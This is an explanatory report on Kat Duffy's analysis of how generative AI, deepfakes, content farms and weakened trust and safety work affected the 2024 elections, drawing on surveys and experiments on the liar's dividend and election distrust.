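# Kat Duffy on generative AI and the 2024 elections

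## Who Kat Duffy is and what the 2024 election year looked like in advance

Kat Duffy studies digital and cyberspace policy as a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign affairs think tank and membership organisation. In late 2023 she warned that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) could make the 2024 elections easier to disrupt. Over the following months she emphasised public distrust more than any particular fake. By October 2024 she had concluded that AI's effect on results appeared minimal and that the greatest threats were social and domestic.

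### Duffy's career

Duffy had worked in technology policy for twenty-five years when she appeared on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*, in February 2024. According to her Council biography, *Kat Duffy*, she began her career in Colombia with the United Nations refugee agency. Later, at the US State Department and in nonprofit organisations, she oversaw more than $100 million in foreign assistance and philanthropy for democracy and human rights, focusing particularly on digital rights, digital safety and the conduct of technology platforms. She also founded RightsDuff Strategies, a consultancy that advised companies and governments on similar questions.

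Duffy's seat on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) gave her an unusual view of how platforms behave under pressure. She said on the podcast that she had spent five years in the leadership of the initiative, which studied confidential reports on how the largest technology companies handled government demands to remove content or hand over data. According to GNI's *Foster Accountability*, accredited outside assessors review documents and interview staff at member companies. The 2021–2022 round covered eleven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and involved 114 interviews and 88 specific cases, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. The board then judged whether each company was making a good-faith effort. For years only board members had access to this process. Duffy has described governments raiding companies' local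 offices, arresting local employees and seizing servers. Outsiders cannot check most of the underlying files, so they can treat her account of them only as informed testimony.

### Trust and safety

Technology companies use the name "trust and safety" for the work of preventing abuse, fraud, manipulation and other harm to the people who use their services. It differs from cybersecurity in where the danger lies. Someone who breaks into a company's servers to steal passwords is a problem for the security team. Someone who opens an ordinary account and uses it to swindle pensioners is a problem for trust and safety, even though the service has worked exactly as its designers intended. The field's concerns run from spam and harassment to child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. They also include disinformation, which is false information spread by people who know it is false. (Misinformation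 is the same thing without the intent.)

On another podcast with Duffy, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year of AI and Elections* (December 2023), Twitter's former head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, described what such a team did during elections in India. Indian polling staff mark each voter's finger with paint to show that the person has voted. In previous major elections, people on Twitter spread the claim that the paint contained pig's blood. Roth's team took this for an attempt to keep Muslims from voting. Twitter attached fact checks to some of the posts and removed others.

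The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* (2023) describes how companies make such decisions. A company first writes its rules, usually in a short version for the public and a longer one for the staff who enforce them. Software and user complaints then flag posts that may break the rules, and human reviewers handle the cases the software cannot settle. The company can remove a post, leave it up with a warning label, or demote it so that fewer people see it.

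The Indian rumour is hard for such a system to handle because a reviewer has to know how Indians vote, what pig's blood means to a Muslim, and whether the claim is true. The Atlantic Council notes that companies that earn most of their money in English-speaking, Western markets have seldom invested in good detection software for other languages, even where they have many users. Roth said each such claim also takes specialists time, and by late 2023 the companies had cut back many of the teams that do this work.

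### The Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web

Before joining CFR, Duffy directed a large collective study of this field. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has a Digital Forensic Research Lab that investigates disinformation. In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the lab began assembling what became the Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web. Forty experts worked for five months, and the Atlantic Council published *Scaling Trust on the Web* in June 2023. The members, including Roth, came from universities, civil rights groups and companies such as Discord, Roblox and OpenAI. Katie Harbath, founder of the consultancy Anchor Change, contributed from outside the task force and later wrote an article with Duffy in *Foreign Affairs* on protecting the 2024 elections.

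The members and outside experts gave their views in interviews and roundtables, under a rule against identifying speakers. Duffy's staff consolidated the results and noted that the analysis did not represent any individual member's opinion. *Scaling Trust on the Web* is therefore good evidence of what experienced practitioners agreed on in early 2023, but weaker evidence of the size of any particular harm, because the task force mostly gathered judgements and did not run experiments. Two philanthropic funders, Schmidt Futures and the Hewlett Foundation, paid for the work, and the members addressed most of their recommendations to philanthropies.

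The members' broadest point of agreement was that "that which occurs offline will occur online". They wrote that no technology had cured racism, sexism or struggles for power, and none was likely to. They added that product design is never neutral, because products enter a society where some groups already suffer more than others. They also expected risks to grow faster than laws and institutions could respond.

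Much of the rest concerns incentives. Platforms do not bear all the costs of the harm that happens on them, so they tend to spend too little on preventing it, which the members called a market failure. Executives often see trust and safety as a pure expense, investors rarely ask about it, and there is no accepted measure for telling a good team from a poor one. New European rules on platforms were starting to change these incentives, but several members feared that companies would do only the legal minimum and move staff away from languages and countries that regulators were not watching.

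The task force also found that academics, journalists and civil society groups outside the companies had a great deal of expertise and were under growing pressure. Governments had proposed about a hundred laws since 2015 to restrict civil society organisations. Researchers and trust and safety staff faced harassment campaigns that members believed were meant to scare them off the work. More than a hundred thousand people worked in the field, most of them content moderators. Many of those worked for contractors in countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines, far from anyone with the power to act on what they noticed. The task force also urged the field to learn from older fields, chiefly cybersecurity and human rights law, and from the games industry, which had years of experience with live voice chat and child users.

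The task force's main concern about generative AI was that it would produce far more convincing false material, because the new tools cut the money, time and skill needed to make it. This material would include deepfakes, which are realistic audio, video or images, made or altered with AI, that show something that did not happen. Moderators would have more fakes to deal with, and each one would be harder to spot. The members thought audiences were less prepared for false images and video than for false text. They admitted that nobody yet knew what a targeted campaign built on cheap video and voice would look like.

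*Scaling Trust on the Web* also suggested that generative AI might help defenders catch spam, label suspect material, or build better detection software for neglected languages. But the models of 2023 could not reliably tell true from false, and they needed retraining whenever a company changed its rules. None of this is a forecast about votes. Large numbers of cheap fakes could overwhelm moderators and still persuade hardly anyone, and the paper does not estimate persuasion.

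The most practical proposals dealt with sharing tools and knowledge. Small companies often build their safety systems from scratch, and only after something has gone wrong. The task force proposed a nonprofit "accelerator" that would develop free tools, collect tools donated by large companies, and distribute them at little or no cost. One example is hash matching, in which software computes a short digital fingerprint of a known harmful file and then looks for copies. Another is a single channel for researchers to warn many platforms at once. The members saw limits to what tools could do. Companies have different rules on matters such as hate speech, detection software goes out of date, and shared databases of forbidden material raise privacy and control problems.

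Cybersecurity was the model for sharing warnings between companies. Most industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which collects reports of attacks from its members and circulates them. The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) explains the economic reasoning. An attacker wants to use the same method on many victims. If the first victim warns the others quickly, the method becomes unprofitable sooner and the attacker has to spend money on a new one. Sharing developed slowly because companies opposed making it compulsory, worried about competition law and distrusted one another. The United States passed legislation only in 2015. The task force recommended at least one such body for online harms and suggested elections as a possible pilot.

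The comparison is weak in one respect, as the members partly conceded. Governments and security experts broadly agree on what counts as a cyberattack, but there is much less agreement about which political speech is harmful. An elections centre would therefore have to settle arguments that a bank's security team never faces.

Several of the task force's ideas reappear in Duffy's analysis of elections. In *Visualizing 2024*, a set of CFR forecasts from late 2023 by Duffy, Liu and colleagues, she and the research associate Kyle Fendorf called for stronger "feedback loops" among social media companies, researchers, foreign affairs experts and governments. They also worried that attention to the American vote was drawing resources away from elections in other countries. On the podcast with Roth, she said AI makes longstanding problems worse and pointed out that people may spread falsehoods purely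 for profit.

### The election calendar

Duffy put the number of countries with national elections in 2024 at 78. She named India, Mexico, South Africa, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, as well as the European Parliament. She and Fendorf wrote that the combined population was nearly four billion and that no year before 2048 would have a larger election cycle.

Other published totals ranged from forty countries to nearly 100, largely because people counted different things. The Atlantic Council, in *Elections everywhere all at once* (2023), counted 83 national elections in the same 78 countries, since a country can hold more than one in a year. Local votes explain another part of the difference. The Center for Humane Technology, in *How Will AI Affect the 2024 Elections?* (2023), first gave a total of seventy countries, then corrected it to say that forty would vote nationally and that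 the total reached seventy only with other elections included. The Signal's *Year of the ballot* (2024) gave a total of more than 80 local and national elections. The International Republican Institute, in *The free world should celebrate 2024 as a landmark year for democracy*, gave the highest figure, nearly 100 countries with "electoral contests". It included Russia and Iran, whose elections it expected to be shams.

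Counts of the 2024 elections can differ because the European Parliament election takes place in twenty-seven countries and can be counted as one election or twenty-seven. Plans also changed. For example, Duffy and Fendorf listed Ukraine, which held no national election in 2024 because it was under martial law. The Center for Humane Technology's count of forty is still hard to reconcile with Duffy's 78, unless the Center used a much stricter definition of a democratic election.

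Duffy's figure of four billion, like the 4.2 billion in Zócalo Public Square's *2024 Will Be the Biggest Election Year in World History*, includes everyone who lives in the countries holding elections, even children. The Center for Humane Technology's figure of just over two billion refers to voters. The popular claim that half of humanity could vote in 2024 confuses total population with the number of voters.

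Duffy's count has held up reasonably well. The Council on Foreign Relations' retrospective, *A Year of Elections and Democratic Challenges*, still put the total at some eighty countries and four billion people. For a trust and safety team, each country had its own voting rules, languages and equivalents of the rumour about pig's blood.

### What generative AI could produce by late 2023

Duffy explained that anyone could alter a text and that altering a photograph had become fairly easy, but audio was technically harder, and good video took training and money. The newer models could produce all of these quickly, cheaply and in many languages. She predicted that a schoolchild with a $1.99 app would soon be able to make fakes that had once required the resources of a state.

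AI-generated video was already cheap to make. The podcast's host, Gabrielle Sierra, cited videos in Bangladesh in which AI-generated newscasters accused American diplomats of interfering in the country's coming election. The videos reportedly cost as little as $24 a month to make. A year earlier, pro-China accounts had posted videos of American-looking newscasters made with software from Synthesia, a British company. Both cases show what people could make, but not that viewers believed it.

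Much misleading material is made without AI. Cheap fakes, for example, are made by cropping a photograph, slowing down a recording or putting a false caption on old footage. And not every AI-made image is disinformation. In February 2024 Duffy said that pornographic fakes of women running for office and AI pictures that are obviously jokes are technically the same thing, but that people value them very differently. Because deepfakes exist, politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

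An influence operation is an organised, often covert effort to sway public opinion or trust in institutions. It may use any of these materials or plain text. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tracks a narrower category that depends on fake accounts, which it defines as "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal". Duffy and Fendorf reported that Meta had disclosed more than two hundred such operations across more than a hundred countries since 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release.

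## How Duffy thought generative AI could damage an election

Duffy thought generative AI would harm elections mainly by making people distrust them. Cheap tools would let many more people produce convincing fakes before society had agreed on how to use the tools. Some would make fakes for political reasons and others for money, and voters on different platforms would see different ones. Eventually many voters might stop believing the election itself was honest.

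She developed this argument over ten months and never set it out in one place. Parts of it come from the December 2023 podcast with Roth and her February 2024 podcast interview with James Lindsay of the Council. The rest comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Virtual Public Forum on Election 2024* (2024), a panel on 2 October with Elaine Kamarck of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Duffy told the panel that the greatest threats were "sociological".

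### More fakes and no agreed rules

On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Roth, Duffy said that the speed, scale and low cost of the new tools might make AI a game changer. Her argument holds even if AI propaganda is no more persuasive than human propaganda. Roth cited Stanford Internet Observatory research in which AI-written propaganda was sometimes more persuasive, but added that nobody yet knew whether it would change what voters believed or did. Duffy was more concerned with how many people could now try. If each fake costs almost nothing, they can keep trying even when most of their fakes fail.

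Duffy described the situation as a "post-market, pre-norms space", meaning that companies had started selling AI tools before legislators had passed laws about them and before people had agreed, even informally, on when it was acceptable to use them. In October 2024 she said that people hadn't agreed on this even within households and schools.

In North Carolina, a Democratic political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on campaigns) called Americans for Prosparody ran AI-generated advertisements against Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor. It showed Robinson repeating his own statements in new settings and gave him about fourteen fingers, so viewers could hardly mistake the advertisements for real footage.

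In Indiana, a Republican campaign ad used AI to alter a photograph of an opponent's rally so that the signs behind her carried a false message about gas stoves. Duffy thought the result looked quite realistic. State law required campaigns to disclose such uses of AI. According to Duffy, the campaign first ran the ad without a disclosure, then called the omission a mistake, added the disclosure and kept running the ad. She described the advertiser as the Republican candidate for Senate, but it appears to have been Mike Braun, a sitting senator who was running for governor.

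A ban on AI in campaign advertising would have stopped an obvious joke in North Carolina, while Indiana's disclosure rule let a misleading photograph stay in circulation. Duffy also doubted that disclosure changes how people absorb an image, and later research partly supports her. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a policy message as AI-generated made it no less persuasive, although most participants believed the label. But a reader can reasonably accept a good argument from a machine, whereas viewers learn from a label on a doctored photograph that the event did not happen. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment closer to the Indiana case. Deepfake videos hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers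 realised the videos were fake, though most of the damage faded within a week.

American states have still mostly relied on disclosure. By April 2026, 31 had laws on political deepfakes, and most of these laws exempted material that carried a disclosure, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

### Content farms and separate audiences

Content farms are businesses that mass-produce online material to earn money from clicks, whether or not it is true. Duffy repeatedly brought them up because people tend to assume that anyone who spreads political falsehoods wants a political result.

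She told the October panel how these farms make money. The people running a farm watch what gets the most clicks and make more of it. As an account's audience grows, the platform can earn more from advertising beside its posts. The account then gains the status of a recognised "creator", which makes it harder to remove, and it keeps adding subscribers and advertising revenue. Duffy said such farms operated on the border between Thailand and Myanmar, in Malaysia, and in parts of Latin America and Africa. On the podcast with Roth, she said their workers could make a very good living by local standards, and called the business "just a gig economy".

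An invented scandal about a candidate can be very profitable for a content farm. Duffy imagined a completely false equivalent of the *Access Hollywood* tape, the recording of Donald Trump that became a scandal in the 2016 election. Roth pointed out that the business is older than generative AI, since teenagers in Macedonia made money that year from fake pro-Trump articles they wrote by hand. The new tools make production cheaper, but farms still have to compete for the same limited amount of attention. Neither Duffy nor Roth gave figures for what farms earn or produce, so it is hard to tell how much difference cheaper production made.

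What people see also depends heavily on which platform they use, because each has its own rules, staff and way of making money. Duffy said that someone who relies on Telegram or TikTok may in some respects live in a different reality from someone on Instagram or Facebook, even within one family. She thought this also led people to distrust independent news outlets, because those outlets seemed to leave out things they had seen elsewhere.

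False material moves between these audiences too. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Lindsay, Duffy explained that a company can delete a video only from its own service. Anyone who has recorded the video can post it on a platform with looser rules, and from there it comes back. These copies do not include any fact check attached to the original post.

### Why Duffy ranked audio as the highest risk

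Duffy told the October panel that the danger from fakes would grow in the last week or so before the vote. She considered audio deepfakes the "highest risk" because people have the fewest mental tools for checking them. A listener has only the voice to judge, without the mouth, hands and surroundings visible in a video. She said audio fakes had already appeared in several elections abroad. The best-known case is a recording that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 vote.

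The experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, researchers tested 2,215 people on authentic and fabricated political speeches. Participants told them apart more accurately with sound and pictures than with text alone. But if fewer cues make a fake more dangerous, a transcript should be even more dangerous than a recording. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people believed deepfake videos about as readily as false text or audio. Audio does not seem to be unusually convincing in itself. Duffy's ranking makes more sense as a judgement that a recording feels like proof in a way that a transcript does not, and still gives the listener little to check.

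### The liar's dividend

Duffy worried at least as much that fakes would make people doubt genuine evidence. She credited the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney with the term "liar's dividend", and summed up the idea as "if everything can be fake, nothing can be true".

Duffy again used Robinson as her example. Offensive posts had been found under a username he had used on several websites. Robinson said the posts were AI-generated and part of a conspiracy against him. Duffy thought this very unlikely, because a forger would have had to plant matching posts on different platforms over many years. The simpler explanation was that one man had kept reusing a username. A few years earlier, she argued, people would have discussed what the posts showed about the candidate. Because of Robinson's denial, they debated whether the posts were real and never discussed his fitness for office.

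Politicians denied embarrassing evidence long before AI, so it matters how much calling the evidence fake adds to a denial. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on this, run in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office. Some read the remark and others watched it on video.

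The researchers then showed some participants a false response from the politician, written for the experiment. One version appealed to general confusion, with the line "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, 2024). Another blamed the politician's opponents. In four of the five experiments, the comparison group saw no response. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

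Among people who had read about the scandal, the appeal to confusion raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) These effects are modest, but they come from a single statement. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent, and opposition fell even among people from the other party.

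Video was much harder to deny. In three of the four tests with video, the false claim did not significantly raise support for the politician. The exception came just after the November 2022 elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers suggested this may have been because partisan feeling was high or because more people had heard of deepfakes.

Robinson's posts were text, and the experiments found a liar's dividend for text. But in the one experiment that included an ordinary denial, claiming the story was misinformation did not work significantly better than denying it. That weakens Duffy's contrast with earlier years, because Robinson might have changed the subject just as well by saying somebody had impersonated him. Duffy also uses "liar's dividend" to mean a general loss of trust, not only the politician's gain. Schiff and colleagues found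 the gain, but no drop in trust in the media compared with when the politician said nothing. They could not test what years of such claims might do.

Their last experiments took place in the month ChatGPT was released, and video may have become easier to dismiss since then. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. They asked participants to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they claimed the video was a deepfake, and 2.97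 and 3.01 when they apologised.

This is not a straightforward replication, because Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about video with silence, whereas an apology confirms the misconduct and probably harms the politician. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the advantage came from participants believing the video was fake. The participants also could not vote in American elections and had no party to defend.

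Barari and colleagues found that people often mistook real scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. Their experiments involved 5,724 people in autumn 2020, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

The tactic failed in a case from Sudan. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a tweet that dismissed a genuine audio recording as AI-generated. Most commenters rejected the claim because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not produce. This reasoning relied on the limits of the technology at the time, so it may not protect people for long.

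### Distrust of the vote

Duffy worried most that people would stop trusting elections. She told Roth in 2023 that bad information had done the most harm in past elections by sowing distrust in the electoral process. In her view, people who do not believe their vote was counted cannot believe they live in a democracy. The podcast's host cited an Axios poll in which a third of Americans said AI would make them less trusting of the 2024 results.

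That poll recorded people's guesses about their own future feelings. *False failures, real distrust* reports an experiment in which people were shown a deepfake about an infrastructure failure. The deepfake raised distrust of government in the United States by about a quarter of a standard deviation but had no measurable effect in Singapore.

On the October panel, Duffy cited a poll by Issue One, an American group that campaigns for political reform. Two polling firms had questioned 1,500 adults online between 3 and 9 September 2024. Issue One's *National Survey* (2024) gives the wording. The pollsters asked, "regardless of who wins, how much will you trust the election results in November?" They then asked what would happen if the respondent's own candidate "loses the election". Issue One's *Most Americans are Satisfied with the U.S. Electoral System* (2024) and the survey slides report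 these answers:

| Answer | All adults | Harris supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust "a lot", whoever wins | 37% | 60% | 21% |
| Trust "a lot" if own candidate loses | 31% | 45% | 18% |
| Trust "a lot" or "somewhat", whoever wins | 75% | 93% | 63% |
| Trust "a lot" or "somewhat" if own candidate loses | 61% | 79% | 44% |

Duffy quoted 37, 60 and 21 percent. She gave the first figure correctly but described the other two as the shares who would trust the result a lot if their own candidate lost. The correct figures for that question are 45 and 18 percent, so she overstated the gap between the two camps. By counting only people who would trust the result "a lot", she also made the public look more suspicious than it was. Issue One gave no margin of error because the sample included people who had volunteered for the polling panel.

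The poll is better evidence of distrust than of AI's part in it. Issue One blamed the distrust largely on Trump's false insistence that he had won in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. In another pre-election poll, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2024* (2024), 67 percent of Republicans trusted Trump and his campaign for accurate information on the outcome, while 51 percent trusted official certifications. These results fit Duffy's view that the problem was social and suggest that it would have been serious without generative AI.

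Duffy told the panel that reports of foreign influence, cyberattacks and deepfakes were feeding people's fears, although she saw no evidence that the election would be less secure than earlier ones. Warnings like hers could also feed those fears. Schiff and colleagues acknowledged that research in their field can make people more distrustful by telling them about deepfakes.

### Kamarck's "perfect storm"

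Kamarck gave technology a larger role. She called the 2024 election a "perfect storm" because anyone could now make fakes that were hard to detect, and because Americans were so polarised that many would believe almost anything bad about the other side. The race was also very close, and she said a false story could swing a state by persuading a couple of thousand people, even if hundreds of thousands dismissed it.

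This is a good answer to the objection that disinformation persuades very few people, since a few votes may decide a close race. Survey experiments could not rule out an effect that small. But polarisation also weakens her argument, because the people most ready to believe the worst about a candidate are mostly people who would never have voted for that candidate. To change the result, a story has to affect people who are undecided about whom to support or whether to vote.

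Kamarck's main example was the rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating their neighbours' pets. She traced it from local Facebook groups through a neo-Nazi group to accounts with millions of followers on X. One of these accounts posted a photograph of police arresting a woman with a dead cat. The photograph was real, but it came from Canton, Ohio, and the woman was not Haitian. J.D. Vance, the Republican candidate for vice president, repeated the rumour, and Trump did so in a televised debate the next day.

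Nobody in Kamarck's account needed AI to do this. Her account better illustrates Duffy's remark that "the call is coming from inside the house", by which Duffy meant that Americans were spreading most of the harmful material, even when foreigners had started it. Kamarck said she loved Duffy's description of the problem as sociological. But Kamarck feared that a lie could change who won, while Duffy feared that people would refuse to believe the result. In Springfield, the harm came before election day. The city received thirty-three bomb threats, officials evacuated public buildings, and the state put police in every school.

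## Whether platforms, researchers and election authorities could cope

A rumour like the one in Springfield does less harm when somebody notices it early and can contact both the officials who know the facts and the platforms that carry it. Duffy doubted that this would happen often enough in 2024. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Roth, she said there was "a lot more to worry about" but no matching increase in the resources or research capacity to deal with it. Platforms could not study every country closely, so independent researchers and the US government often had to alert them to problems in countries that mattered little to them commercially. She thought this exchange of information was "far more endangered" than before earlier elections.

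### What Meta's takedowns show

For the *Visualizing 2024* forecasts by Duffy and colleagues, Duffy and Fendorf used Meta's takedowns of influence operations as a rough guide to where trouble was likely. Meta was a sensible source because it had close to four billion monthly users across Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, and good tools for analysing their activity. Its roughly two hundred takedowns, spread over more than a hundred countries, show that covert manipulation was a worldwide problem well before ChatGPT.

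Meta's takedown reports are less useful for ranking countries by risk. Meta can count only the operations it finds, so a country may have a clean record because nobody was looking there. Operations on Telegram or TikTok appear only if they also use Meta's services. Meta's definition also requires fake accounts, which leaves out anyone who spreads a falsehood under their own name. Nor does a takedown show whether the operation changed anyone's mind. If Meta disclosed fewer operations the following year, outsiders would not know whether the number of operations had fallen or Meta had fewer people investigating them.

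The feedback loops that Duffy and Fendorf wanted would fill some of these gaps, because researchers and diplomats see things that a company's software misses.

### How one loop worked in 2020

Fast Company Middle East's *Misinformation research is under attack. So what’s the plan for 2024?* describes a successful response to a false claim of election fraud. In late September 2020, photographs spread on Twitter of what looked like at least a thousand postal ballots in dumpsters in Sonoma County, California. Many people took them as proof of fraud. Researchers at the University of Washington, who belonged to an academic coalition called the Election Integrity Partnership, telephoned the county's election officials. The photographs showed empty ballots from 2018, which the county was throwing away as state law required. California had not yet sent out any ballots for 2020. The county published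 a correction within hours, and the researchers passed it to the platforms, which removed the original tweet.

By late 2023 this loop could have broken at almost any point. The researchers might not have seen the photographs, because Twitter and Reddit had sharply raised what they charged outsiders to follow posts in bulk. Kate Starbird, one of the Partnership's leaders, called it "an open question" whether election officials would still pick up the phone. Researchers had also become wary of contacting platforms, because House Republicans were publishing their old reports as evidence of censorship. A platform that received the warning might have left the post up. YouTube had stopped prohibiting false claims of widespread fraud in American presidential elections, and Meta was accepting political advertisements that said the 2020 election was rigged.

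### Platforms

On the podcast, Roth said that the technology industry's layoffs in 2023 had fallen especially hard on trust and safety, above all on people working on misinformation and elections. He had already told a panel in September 2023 that platforms would have fewer resources in 2024 than in 2022 or 2018, Miller (2023) reported in *Concerns Mount Over Social Media and 2024 Elections*. Adler, Dougall and Jain (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Seismic Shifts* from interviews with 31 people, including current and former employees of technology companies.

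Roth expected American voters to be the best protected, because American regulators and advertisers put the most pressure on the companies. Most people voting in 2024 lived elsewhere. Coda Story, a news outlet, complained that Meta had publicly set out election plans only for the United States. Meta told Fast Company that it was still investing in safety teams and preparing for elections around the world. Neither statement establishes how many people were monitoring elections such as Indonesia's.

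Duffy was as concerned about the companies' priorities as about their abilities. She told Lindsay on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that large American platforms can remove a video within minutes or hours when they want to, as they have done with live-streamed shootings. X, by contrast, left sexually explicit fakes of Taylor Swift up for hours in early 2024 while her fans tried to get them removed.

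At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, a group of the companies pledged to work with academics and civil society against deceptive uses of AI in elections, according to the legal and policy site Just Security. The International Foundation for Electoral Systems, which supports election authorities, published eleven guidelines in 2024 and announced them in *Tech impacts every election*. The guidelines call for better channels between companies and election authorities and for help to smaller firms, according to the Organization of American States in *Support for the Election Integrity Guidelines*. They are close to what Duffy and Fendorf had asked for, but they are voluntary.

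After the American vote, Duffy chaired the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Understanding the Information Environment of the 2024 Election* (2024) and asked Harbath whether the companies had simply stopped trying. Harbath said it was a mistake to lump them together. X, Truth Social, Rumble and similar sites did little moderation or had cut their staff heavily. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had years of practice, while TikTok, OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this work for the first time. Harbath once ran Facebook's election work and now advises technology companies, so she knows the subject well but is not impartial. Still, her answer fits the evidence better than the view that the companies had generally stopped trying.

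Meta cut back further in January 2025, when it announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users.

### Researchers

In *A Battle for Better Information*, Starbird (2023) recounts that she had studied online attacks on other people for more than a decade before she became a target herself. She and colleagues at Stanford faced subpoenas, public records requests and lawsuits. Representative Jim Jordan, who led a House inquiry, accused the government, universities and technology companies of working together through the Partnership to censor Americans.

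The accusation has some basis, since researchers did send platforms posts by Americans, and platforms removed some of them. But the Partnership could not order a platform to do anything, and in the Sonoma case it supplied a fact that anyone could check with the county. The critics have more of a point when a report concerns an opinion or a disputed interpretation.

Starbird told Fast Company Middle East that reporting posts to companies had never been the most important part of her job. She planned to keep tracing rumours in 2024 but publish her findings openly. Publishing openly answers part of the complaint about secret pressure, but it is slower because researchers who expect hostile readers have to choose their words carefully. She also said some colleagues had decided to study something else.

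Losing access to data may do more lasting damage. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University says researchers used to notice rumours first on Twitter, then follow them to other platforms. In late 2023 Meta opened a new library of public Facebook and Instagram posts, but only to approved researchers at qualified institutions. In August 2024, less than three months before the American election, it closed CrowdTangle, an older tool that many journalists had used. Money has also become scarcer, because in April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation.

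### Federal agencies and *Murthy v. Missouri*

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Lawyers call such pressure "jawboning". Duffy's example of the material in dispute was "Sharpiegate", a false rumour that machines would not read ballots marked with Sharpie pens. The central question in the case was where persuasion becomes coercion. Officials may give companies information and try to persuade them, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce a company into suppressing speech.

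In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred many agencies from talking to platforms about a range of topics. The order also listed subjects they could still discuss. Duffy told Lindsay that the ban and the exceptions were so broad that they contradicted each other, and that a cautious government lawyer could not tell what the order allowed. The Supreme Court suspended the order that autumn, but Duffy said in February 2024 that agencies were still acting as though it applied. She thought congressional subpoenas had also made individual officials afraid.

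Duffy thought that officials knew the companies had the final say, and that the companies knew they could refuse. She was judging American officials against the raids and arrests she had learned of at the Global Network Initiative, which is a high threshold for coercion. A company can also feel pressure from polite officials if their government is deciding whether to regulate it.

She thought the silence would harm other countries too. American diplomats had been able to tell a platform, for instance, that ethnic violence was rising in Cameroon and that the platform was failing to enforce its own rules there. Now, she said, the United States might be the only government that believed it could not raise such problems with the companies.

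In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the states and users had no standing to sue, so it did not decide where persuasion becomes coercion. At an October panel, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR-Brookings Institution Election 2024 Virtual Public Event* (2024), Duffy said one "immediate impact" of the case was that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) "no longer engages on questions of content". She said the federal agency, which helps protect election systems, dealt only with cybersecurity and threats to networks.

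The ruling did not require this, since the government had won. Agencies had pulled back long before the Supreme Court ruled, according to Duffy's account in February, so fear of further lawsuits and subpoenas better explains CISA's caution. The agency still addressed disinformation, and one of its senior advisers, Cait Conley, spoke to state and local officials about foreign disinformation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Elections and Foreign Influence*.

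Duffy still saw a clear role for government against foreign campaigns, because a Russian propaganda group has no First Amendment rights in the United States. The subtitle of "Defending the Year of Democracy", her January 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article with Harbath, likewise refers to protecting the year's elections "from Hostile Actors". It is harder for government to act when Americans repeat a foreign story, because the Constitution protects their speech wherever the story came from.

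Even the work against foreign campaigns has shrunk. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024. In February 2025 CISA put election security staff on leave. It also stopped funding the centre through which American election offices shared warnings of cyberattacks. Duffy's task force had wanted a body much like it for online harms.

### State election officials

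Each state sets its own rules for American elections, and counties and towns do most of the work of running them. No national office is in charge, which makes a national vote very hard to rig. But a false claim can start in any of thousands of places, and local officials may be the only ones who know enough to answer it.

Counting also takes longer in some states than in others. In 2024, Pennsylvania did not let counties open postal ballots before election day. Duffy said at the Council on Foreign Relations panel that several secretaries of state, the officials who oversee voting in most states, had told her their procedures might not produce a clear result on election day. The longer people waited for a winner, the more time conspiracy theories would have to grow. She wanted faster results, but officials could hardly change their counting laws a month before the election, and a rushed count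 could produce mistakes that feed suspicion.

Kamarck was more confident in the states. In 2020 some Republicans claimed that China had sent 40,000 ballots for Joe Biden to Arizona, and people examined ballots there for traces of bamboo. Kamarck said officials had learned from this to explain things they used to take for granted, such as where they print ballots and how they lock them up. Representatives of both main parties also watch the count, and each has a reason to expose any cheating by the other. She said Trump's side lost 61 of the 62 lawsuits it filed over the 2020 result.

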